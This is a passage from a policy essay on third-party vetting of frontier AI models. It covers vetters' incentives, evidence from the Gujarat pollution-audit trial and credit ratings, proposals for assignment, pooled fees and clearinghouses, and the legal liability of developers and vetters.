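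| L | The vetter's loss when that happens | $50 million |
| s | Chance that a failing verdict loses the client | 0.5 |
| B | What the client is worth to the vetter | $10 million |
| c | Extra cost of thorough work | $1 million |

gain from thorough work = h(dT − dP)(qL − sB) − c

Thorough work makes a difference only when the AI model has a serious flaw that perfunctory work would miss. With these numbers, that happens in 5 per cent of examinations (0.1 × 0.5). Finding the flaw then spares the vetter an expected loss of $10 million from later exposure but costs it $5 million in expected lost business. That net gain of $5 million, made in 5 per cent of examinations, averages $250,000 per examination. Thorough work costs an extra $1 million each time, so it leaves the vetter $750,000 worse off on average.

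If a missed flaw does $1 billion of damage whenever it comes to light, the thorough examination saves the public $10 million in expected damage for an extra $1 million, provided the developer fixes what the vetter finds.

A sponsor can change the vetter's incentives by taking the choice of vetter away from the developer, so that the vetter no longer loses the client by failing a model. It can also commission back-checks, which are independent re-examinations of a sample of the vetter's work. Suppose these raise the chance that careless vetting is exposed from 0.2 to 0.6.

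| Arrangement | s | q | Gain from thorough work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the vetter | 0.5 | 0.2 | −$0.75 million |
| Sponsor assigns the vetter | 0 | 0.2 | −$0.5 million |
| Developer chooses, with back-checks | 0.5 | 0.6 | +$0.25 million |
| Sponsor assigns, with back-checks | 0 | 0.6 | +$0.5 million |

In this example, back-checks alone are enough to make thorough work pay, but assignment alone is not. If a single client is worth more to the vetter, say $30 million, back-checks alone leave thorough work $250,000 short of paying for itself, and the vetter needs both measures to make it worthwhile. With neither measure, the vetter would rather not find the flaw even if the search were free, because a failing verdict would cost it $15 million in expected business, while later exposure would cost it only $10 million. Vetters could easily face these incentives in a market with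 a handful of rich developers.

The vetter's fee does not appear in the formula, because a vetter on a flat fee receives it however hard it works. A higher fee therefore does not by itself make the vetter more careful, though it gives the vetter more to lose if a sponsor later strikes it off. Cheaper testing helps more directly. In the original example, thorough work would pay if its extra cost fell below $250,000. This supports the proposal by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for testing equipment that all evaluators share. Safer AI models weaken the incentive to be thorough, because if serious flaws become half as common, thorough work brings the vetter half the benefit at the same cost.

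The formula leaves out professional pride, which makes many people work harder than they need to, and false alarms, which more testing might increase. It also assumes that a vetter either passes or fails a model. A real vetter can report a flaw in mild terms, which may keep the client and gives the vetter some defense if the flaw later does harm.

### The pollution trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high potential to pollute to hire an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the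 plant and the regulator.

The old scheme's rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report and void its reports on other plants. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Proper measurement at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

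The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
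4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the reports of both groups of auditors against what the colleges found.

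| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' soot readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of soot readings as above the limit, while the back-checkers found 59 per cent above it. The new system removed most of the false reporting, but a remaining cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that some continued.

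Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, where someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work. That makes it unlikely that the trial simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest reports reduced pollution where a plant had reason to expect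 the regulator to act on them.

The sample was too small to test the four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also seem to have become more accurate, even at plants under the old system. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are only tentative evidence. The researchers think that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and do no more work, and without assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win clients.

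### How far the trial carries over to AI

A back-checker in Gujarat could repeat a measurement with the same instrument in the same smokestack. Vetters of AI models have no agreed set of tests, so two honest examinations may reach different results, which would make a bonus for accuracy hard to run. But a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for the second examiner, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

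The small number of developers is a bigger problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and a firm that audited many plants could expect a back-check eventually. A vetter that wrote three reports a year, each with a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, would have a 51 per cent chance of avoiding one that year. A sponsor in such a small market would need to back-check most reports, using back-checkers who did not hope to win the same work. Gujarat used colleges that never audited this class of plant, but few organisations can test a frontier model.

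The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether an industry would pay into one. It also doesn't suggest that honest reports alone make a developer careful. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can decline a vetter's recommendations without being fined, which puts it closer to the position of a plant slightly over the limit than to that of a plant about to lose its electricity.

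Despite these differences, the trial is strong evidence that certificates, limits on long relationships with clients and the threat of being struck off are not enough to keep auditors honest when clients choose them and nobody checks their readings.

### Competition among credit-rating agencies

Research on credit ratings shows what can happen when clients still choose who assesses them and gain another firm to choose from. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower pays for the grade, and investors use it for free.

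Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business, until Fitch grew into a serious competitor. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it rose much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

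Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose, tracked the bonds' market yields less closely, and predicted default less accurately. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was small, companies with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ("investment") grades, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large.

Fitch's growth across industries wasn't random, so something other than competition might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn tested the obvious alternatives. Fitch's growth had no clear relation to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Companies' accounts predicted default as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, so Fitch had not just moved into industries where default was hard to foresee. These checks make competition a likely cause, though they can't prove it as a randomised trial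 could.

One possible explanation is that competition reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation (a fall in L in the formula), so the agency had less reason to protect it. Another is that borrowers shopped for lenient ratings. But almost every corporate bond that Fitch rated also had ratings from the two older agencies, so borrowers were not simply replacing a strict agency with a lenient one.

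Shopping can do harm even when every examiner is honest. In their 2012 theoretical paper *The Credit Ratings Game*, Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro showed that competition can make a ratings market work worse if issuers can buy only the most favourable rating and some investors take ratings at face value. In the illustration above, a thorough vetter misses a serious flaw 20 per cent of the time. If a developer quietly hires three such vetters and their mistakes are independent, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will miss the flaw and give the developer a favourable report to publish. To prevent this, a sponsor could require developers to disclose every examination they commission. New York's attorney general tried a related remedy in 2008 with an agreement that made issuers pay for ratings upfront.

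Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The evidence on competition is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, for government debt, competition weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share. One possible reason is that a government's finances are largely public, so investors can more easily spot a rating that is too generous. They can't check a vetter's judgment of an unreleased AI model in the same way when the test results are private.

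The problem is probably worse for frontier AI than it was for corporate bonds, because there are few developers and catastrophes are rare. A rating agency has many clients, and companies default often enough for researchers to test its ratings within three years. Having only a few vetters could help, since a firm with little competition has a valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues note that, without oversight, reporting has been unreliable even in very concentrated American markets.

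### The dispute over competing verifiers

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl argues against the IVOs that Fathom promotes by citing the history of the rating agencies. The agencies had government certification, as IVOs would, and before the 2008 crash banks paid them to rate packages of loans. According to Scholl, if one agency resisted, the bank went to a more compliant one. Agencies that held firm lost business immediately, while lenient agencies were penalized only years later and never severely enough to threaten their survival.

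Scholl expects IVOs to check only what the government's minimum rules require, and to compete on speed and cost. He doubts that customers will prevent this. People buying a building want strict fire codes because they could die in a fire, but some buyers of AI may see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. He also doubts that punishment after a failure will prevent it, because the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000.

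Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, and Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who helped devise regulatory markets, draw the opposite lesson from other industries. They argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that much of the necessary expertise already exists at METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, and cybersecurity and audit firms, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. Hadfield adds in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. She expects a market to draw investment and talent into working that out.

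Supporters of IVOs rely on licensing, and the threat of losing a licence, to keep verifiers honest. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal that would let developers hire their own auditors without government licensing or rules on financial independence and conflicts of interest. A good licensing system would keep out the least competent verifiers and those with obvious conflicts.

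But revocation works only if the government finds out that a verifier has been careless. Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate and could lose it, yet 29 per cent of their readings falsely showed plants as compliant. It took back-checks to detect the bad audits. So the licensing argument is convincing only if the licensing office checks some of the verifiers' work itself or pays somebody to do so.

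The small number of developers further weakens the threat of revocation. Suppose that a verifier's only loss from exposure is its licence, and that the licence is worth as much as all its clients together. With the earlier chances of exposure and of losing a client (q = 0.2 and s = 0.5), a verifier with two equally valuable clients expects to lose 0.4 of a client's worth by missing a flaw and 0.5 by reporting it. Even if the search cost nothing, the verifier would need at least three such clients to be better off finding and reporting the flaw. Lawsuits or a ruined reputation could add to its losses from exposure.

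Assigning verifiers at random, the obvious remedy, would still let them compete for the approval of the sponsor that assigns the work. Scholl therefore overstates his case when he argues that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. In Gujarat, auditors earned more for accuracy, and an AI sponsor could similarly give more assignments to the verifiers with the best methods. Judging those methods would require expertise, but so does licensing. Developers would lose some of the benefit of competition on speed, and the sponsor would need deadlines to keep verifiers from working slowly.

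Fathom has conceded part of the point. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for everyday harms, and acknowledges that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part better. It also leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several. The two sides therefore disagree less about vetting frontier models than their articles suggest.

Scholl's worry about minimum effort is harder to answer. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do the least they can. Assigning the vetter does not change that, so the licensing office has to set a demanding minimum and keep raising it as tests improve.

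### Random assignment

The remedies act on different parts of the incentive, so a sponsor can combine them.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness with few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A failing verdict no longer loses the client | Few qualified vetters to draw from |
| Pooled fees | The developer can no longer reward or punish with money | One large contributor can threaten to leave |
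| Rotation | The client is worth less as the end of the term approaches | The same few vetters soon come round again |
| Ban on consulting | The client is worth less | Excludes some large firms with useful skills |
| Ban on holding shares | A failing verdict no longer reduces the vetter's own wealth | Excludes many people who know the technology |

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators by criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic deserves credit for suggesting that it give up its current freedom to choose its evaluators, though no law yet requires it to do so.

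A single draw from all evaluators would not suit AI vetting, because evaluators specialise. SecureBio, for example, could not easily take over Apollo Research's tests for scheming. A sponsor would need a separate draw for each field. If a field has only one qualified group, a draw is pointless, and the sponsor would do better to pay for a second group to enter.

A vetter needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this is expensive. But they also cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. A long assignment carries this risk no matter who chose the auditor. A term of two or three years, with back-checks throughout, seems a reasonable compromise.

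Assignment also fails if the developer can obstruct a vetter it dislikes. Even if it cannot dismiss the vetter, it may delay access or answer questions slowly. The sponsor therefore needs the power to set what the developer must provide and by when.

### Pooled fees and the clearinghouse

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Top companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

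Six developers paying these amounts would raise $60 million to $300 million a year, several times what CAISI could spend in 2026. The total would grow automatically as developers spent more. But capital spending is a doubtful basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company may spend little on its own buildings and chips, and so pay little for examinations of a very capable model. A charge based on the computing power used in training would avoid this.

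The fund's power to choose vetters matters as much as its power to pay them. If developers paid into the fund but still picked their own vetters, they could no longer bargain over fees, yet lenient vetters would still get more work. If the fund assigned the vetter but the developer paid it directly, the developer might dispute its invoices or offer it other work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines these ideas in a federal body. The proposal, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, has four parts:

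- a clearinghouse through which the government directly oversees AI auditing firms;
- formal accreditation, with minimum standards for auditors;
- an industry fee to finance the auditors and help new ones enter the market;
- neutral assignment of auditors to audits by the clearinghouse.

The clearinghouse would remove both the choice of auditor and the payment from the developer's control, which makes it the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat system. Accreditation would also meet a practical need, since clients cannot tell from the outside which firms can do the work, according to Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* But firms are accredited before they examine anything, and Gujarat's experience shows how little accreditation can guarantee about their later work, so the clearinghouse would also need to pay for back-checks.

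The proposal's most obvious weakness is that the fee is "opt-in". Developers who expect a good report have the most reason to join, while a developer with something to hide can stay out and hire its own vetter. As with Hassabis's industry body, a large contributor could also threaten to leave. Congress could solve both problems by making participation compulsory for frontier developers, or it could make staying out expensive, for example by having federal agencies buy only from developers that take part.

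Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse also needs protection from politics. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and they want private auditors to restore some of the lost neutrality. Yet whoever controls a federal clearinghouse could send strict auditors to a company the president dislikes and lenient ones to an ally. Publicly drawing auditors at random from a published list would make such favouritism much harder, and would be easier to defend in court than an official's judgement about which auditor suits which company.

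California has addressed a smaller part of the problem. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. The registry helps developers and the public find evaluators, but Jefferson Public Radio reports that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine.

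### Rotation and other ties to the developer

Rotation limits how long a vetter can serve the same developer. In the last year of its term, the vetter has no renewal to protect, so it has less to lose from a harsh verdict. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation modelled on the rules for companies listed in the United Kingdom. After the Enron scandal, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

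Rotation does little on its own, because the developer still picks the next vetter and vetters still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. In a market with three or four vetters, a firm that leaves a developer could also expect to return before long. Rotation is more useful when vetters are assigned, because it stops a long relationship with the developer from weakening the vetter's judgement.

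Banning vetters from selling consulting to the developers they vet would reduce how much money they stand to lose by displeasing a client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company, and Congress later restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients. In the illustrative calculation, suppose that $6 million of the client's $10 million value comes from consulting. A ban would then reduce the vetter's loss from thorough work from $0.75 million to $0.6 million, a modest improvement.

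In AI, a strict ban would immediately force Accenture to choose between its evaluation work at Anthropic and its business promoting Anthropic's tools. The field might lose a large firm with plenty of staff, but smaller specialists would then face less competition from firms that can use vetting to win other contracts.

A vetter who owns shares in a developer loses money when a failing verdict delays a launch, and neither assigning vetters to developers nor pooling fees removes that conflict. It is likely to be common, because many people with the right skills have worked for a developer, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time. An outright ban on vetters owning shares would exclude these people when their knowledge was freshest.

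Anthropic suggests a less drastic approach. It would have evaluators disclose shareholdings, board seats and past employment, and raises the possibility of cooling-off periods before an evaluator can take a job with a developer. Disclosure helps a sponsor decide who should work on which examination, but does not remove a financial interest. If a sponsor let someone who still holds OpenAI shares examine Google's models, that person might lose money if Google's models did well. It would be safer to have that person design tests and leave the verdicts to colleagues who own no shares in any developer.

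## Who is legally liable when a vetted model does harm

Suppose a vetter clears a model in March, and in July a criminal gang gets past the model's account checks. The gang uses the model to break into the control systems of 40 American factories and make their machines overheat. The factories suffer $200 million of physical damage, and companies that were waiting for their goods lose another $300 million in trade. Nobody is hurt, and none of the victims ever used the model.

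The gang owes the victims full compensation, but criminals rarely pay, so the victims will look to the developer, the vetter and whoever appointed or vouched for the vetter. Many of the early lawsuits over frontier models concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves, so a court would have to reason mostly from older cases about other products.

### Claims against the developer

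The factories' best claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongs outside a contract) that clearly applies to developers under existing American law.

A 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour produced a rough test of reasonable care. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which:

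cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose that checking customers' identities would have cost the developer $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of this attack from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The checks would have prevented an average of $30 million of harm a year (0.06 × $500 million), or $12 million if the court counted only the physical damage. Both figures exceed the cost of the checks, so the developer was careless to leave them out.

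The developer would answer that the gang did the damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts now tend to accept that answer only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers have warned that criminals could use their models for hacking, and a vetter's test for that ability makes it even harder to claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable misuse because they thought such suits would do more harm than good. Whether the factories win might therefore depend on the state.

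The factories would also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without this model. If the model ran on the developer's computers, its logs might be enough to decide this. If the gang ran its own copy from published weights, there may be no logs, and the factories may never learn that AI was involved.

The companies that were waiting for goods have a much weaker case, because negligence law rarely compensates people whose only loss is financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty where a model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer. That might help the direct victims of a fraud, but probably not companies further down a supply chain, which would struggle to recover lost trade even from a human saboteur. The developer would therefore probably owe at most $200 million of the $500 million.

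Product liability would be easier for the factories in one respect, because it focuses on whether the model was defective and, for some defects, does not require proof of carelessness. But it applies only to products, and no state's courts have clearly decided whether software is one. It also mostly requires a sale or other commercial distribution so, as Ramakrishnan points out, it would not cover stolen weights, many open-weight releases, or accidents during internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

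The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But they exclude damage to property used only for work, so factory owners would have to rely on other law for such damage.

### What a favourable verdict is worth to the developer

A developer sued over harm caused by its model will want to tell the court that an independent verifier cleared the model. Any state that licenses verifiers, as Connecticut does in its pilot, has to decide how much that clearance should count in court.

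Under ordinary negligence law, a private vetter's approval is just evidence of reasonable care. Courts typically treat compliance with regulations as "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability, in the words of van der Merwe and colleagues, and private approval is unlikely to count for more. A legislature can go further by having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, which leaves victims to prove otherwise, or by making certification a complete defence. An early version of California's SB 813 and Dean Ball's proposal both leaned towards a complete defence.

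The choice affects whether the developer installs the identity checks. Suppose a developer with the checks has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, while one without them faces the 10 per cent yearly chance of a $200 million claim. Suppose also that the vetter has overlooked the weakness. The victims' chances of winning are invented.

| What certification does | Chance that the victims win | Developer's expected yearly bill without the checks | Do the $10 million checks pay for themselves? |
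|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as evidence | 80% | $16 million | Yes |
| Creates a presumption of care | 40% | $8 million | No |
| Gives a complete defence | 0% | $0 | No |

A strong liability shield therefore makes the vetter the main protection against flaws the developer could have fixed. That may be worth accepting to persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme, provided the vetters are good. A legislature could reduce the risk by limiting the shield to dangers the vetter examined, so that a certificate about biological weapons would not protect the developer in a lawsuit about hacking.

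The FRONTIER Act does not protect developers from liability. The June draft expressly kept common-law remedies, which are judge-made rights to sue, including for negligence, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The July bill instead preserves "generally applicable" state laws that do not target AI developers. Negligence law should qualify, though a developer found negligent for not hiring an outside tester might argue that the verdict amounts to a new state rule on auditing.

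A vetter's report can also hurt the developer in court. If the report recommended identity checks and the developer declined to add them, the factories' lawyers would have strong evidence against it. The bill requires the developer and the IVO to keep the unredacted report for at least five years. It exempts the government's copy from freedom-of-information requests, but that exemption alone would not stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. Lawsuits could therefore penalise a developer for ignoring recommendations, even though the bill does not.

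Compulsory vetting also repairs a weakness in liability by preventing developers from choosing to remain ignorant of risks. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, since a company that never looked has fewer incriminating documents. He concludes that lawsuits after the fact are inadequate and sometimes perverse, and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to make sure developers investigate.

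### Claims against the vetter

The factories have no contract with the vetter, but American courts have sometimes let people in that position sue a careless inspector. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for allegedly testing the shoes carelessly or not at all, because the seal was meant to make people buy. The court refused to hold the publisher liable if it had been careful, though a manufacturer might be.

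The factory owners never bought the model or saw a certificate, so they can't say that the vetter misled them. *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967) is more useful to them. A fire extinguisher exploded and injured a man, and a federal court in Delaware refused to throw out his claim that Underwriters Laboratories had been negligent in approving its design.

The rule behind many such claims comes from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. It applies to anyone who does work for another, paid or unpaid, and should realise that the work is needed to protect third parties. If that person is careless and physical harm follows, the victims can sue in any of three situations:

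- The carelessness increased the risk. The vetter would say that the flaw was there already and that it only failed to spot it. The factories would reply that the developer would not have launched without a favourable report, which is easier to prove where the law makes approval a condition of release.
- The inspector took over a duty that its client owed to the victims. A vetter that ran the developer's only serious tests for hacking might fit this description. One that merely added a second opinion probably would not.
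- The client or the victims relied on the inspector. If the developer cancelled its own review of the account checks because the vetter was doing one, its reliance is enough, even though the factories knew nothing about it.

"Physical harm" includes damaged machinery but not lost trade, so the vetter's exposure is also limited to about $200 million. If a jury put 10 per cent of the blame on the vetter, its share would be $20 million, more than METR's entire grant from the Audacious Project. The rule covers unpaid work, so METR could be liable even if it vetted the model for free. In some states, victims can collect the whole sum from any party at fault, which matters most when a small developer has published a model's weights and has no money.

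English courts have been more protective of certifiers. In 1995 the House of Lords considered a ship that sank after a surveyor let it sail with temporary repairs. The surveyor worked for a classification society, a body that certifies ships as seaworthy. The cargo's owners had lost about $6 million and recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner. The judges held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because societies that feared lawsuits might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.

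A vetter can limit some of its risk by contract. It can cap what the developer may claim from it, but the cap does not bind the factories. It can also ask the developer to promise to pay any damages that victims win from the vetter. A small nonprofit might be unable to take the work without that promise, but the promise removes much of the vetter's financial reason to be careful and makes the vetter depend on its client's goodwill.

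A private sponsor that only chose the vetter is harder to sue. The factories would usually have to show that it chose carelessly, for instance by assigning a team of biologists to test for hacking.

### Immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The June draft would have made IVOs immune from claims over losses from a model they had audited. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, called this a liability shield. The July bill keeps a narrower version of the shield, though the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention it.

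The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives makes a licensed IVO immune, under federal and state law, from all claims for loss connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. The victim must show that the IVO:

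- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knew that it had no legal or factual justification;
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

The victim needs clear and convincing evidence of all this and can't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations cannot have committed wilful misconduct. The exception covers only injury and death, so the owners of wrecked factories could not use it even if the IVO had fabricated its test results.

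It is uncertain whether the immunity applies to the invented case. Under a literal reading of the bill, the factories could sue the IVO, because a $500 million attack that injures nobody falls below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. On this reading, an IVO could be sued over $900 million of damage but not over $1.1 billion. The IVO would argue that the same weakness could have led to a far larger attack, and that the smaller one is still connected with that risk.

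The immunity could also make an IVO more lenient because it covers only claims that follow a disaster. A developer that lost customers because of a harsh report could still sue the IVO for defamation or breach of contract, while the victims of a catastrophe that followed a careless favourable report could not sue. It is also unclear whether the immunity covers subcontractors. The bill says that a specialist who does part of an assessment "shall stand in the place of" the IVO, but the clause then lists obligations and does not mention immunity. A group such as SecureBio would want that clarified before taking such work. The firms that do the annual compliance audits get no immunity.

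Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as creating verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the main thing an immune IVO could lose is its licence. In the earlier payoff model, if $30 million of the vetter's $50 million loss from exposure comes from legal liability, immunity turns the $0.5 million gain from thorough work into a $0.4 million loss, even with assignment and back-checks. Trahan's rewrite of the bill could still change the immunity provision.

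### How finance treats its gatekeepers

American law on share offerings takes a middle course between immunity and unlimited liability. If the document a company files to sell its shares contains a serious falsehood, investors can sue the company and the underwriter, the bank that sells the shares. The company has almost no defence, but the bank isn't liable if it proves due diligence, meaning it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the document. If the bank relied on an expert such as an auditor, it only has to show that it had no reason to doubt the expert. Its liability generally can't exceed the price of the shares it sold to the public.

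In 1968 a federal court in New York rejected this defence from the underwriters of BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, because they had questioned its managers but had not checked the answers against the company's records. Banks faced similar claims from investors after the fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, and paid about $6 billion to settle them.

A similar rule for AI would make the vetter prove that it had examined the account checks itself instead of accepting the developer's description. That would help victims, who can't easily find out what a vetter did. It would also reward vetters for keeping good records, since a vetter that could prove it had tested thoroughly would owe nothing, even if it missed the flaw. Legislators would have to extend the right to sue from buyers to third parties and base the cap on something else, such as a multiple of the vetter's fee.

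Hong Kong relies more on its regulator to hold sponsors to account. A company that wants to list there must hire a licensed bank as its sponsor, and the Securities and Futures Commission sets out what the bank must check. In March 2019 the commission fined UBS, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Standard Chartered a total of HK$787 million, about US$100 million, for careless work on listings, and barred UBS from sponsoring listings for a year. One of those listings was China Forestry, whose sponsors had not properly checked that its forests existed.

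Fines help where victims would struggle to prove their case, because the regulator can punish poor work without showing exactly what harm it caused. But the China Forestry fines came more than nine years after the company listed in 2009, by which time the bankers concerned could have changed jobs. The money also went to the government, not to investors. The one-year ban may be the better model for AI, if enough other vetters can take over the work.

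Credit-rating agencies long argued that the First Amendment protects their ratings as opinions on matters of public concern. On that view, an investor who sues must prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply this protection to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. Standard & Poor's later paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states that it had inflated its ratings before the financial crisis.

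An AI vetter could use the same defence, which would be more likely to succeed for a published report than for one read only by the developer and an official. It would help most if an angry developer sued. It would help less against the factories, which could say they were suing over careless testing, not over anything the vetter had said.

### The breast-implant certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. Its inspectors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before the inspectors arrived. PIP went bankrupt when the fraud came out in 2010, and many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

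A French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay in 2013, an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, and another appeals court found the firm negligent in 2021. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or go through the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the rules. The court let each country decide whether patients could sue.

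The women's claims depended on what the rules had required the certifier to do. If AI rules let a vetter work only from documents and interviews, a vetter that did so could argue that it had done its job, however badly the model behaved. The minimum requirements for an assessment therefore help set the limits of the vetter's liability. The case also shows that a certifier can be sued when the company at fault has no money left, which gives vetters a reason to be wary of small developers.

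### When liability helps and when it drives vetters away

Legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article *Gatekeepers* sets out four conditions under which the law should make an intermediary pay for failing to stop its client's wrongdoing. Frontier AI meets only some of them.

1. Penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it enough. This is true of the largest AI disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. It is less true of a $200 million claim against a company worth hundreds of billions.
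2. The gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to be strict. This is likely when the developer chooses and pays the vetter.
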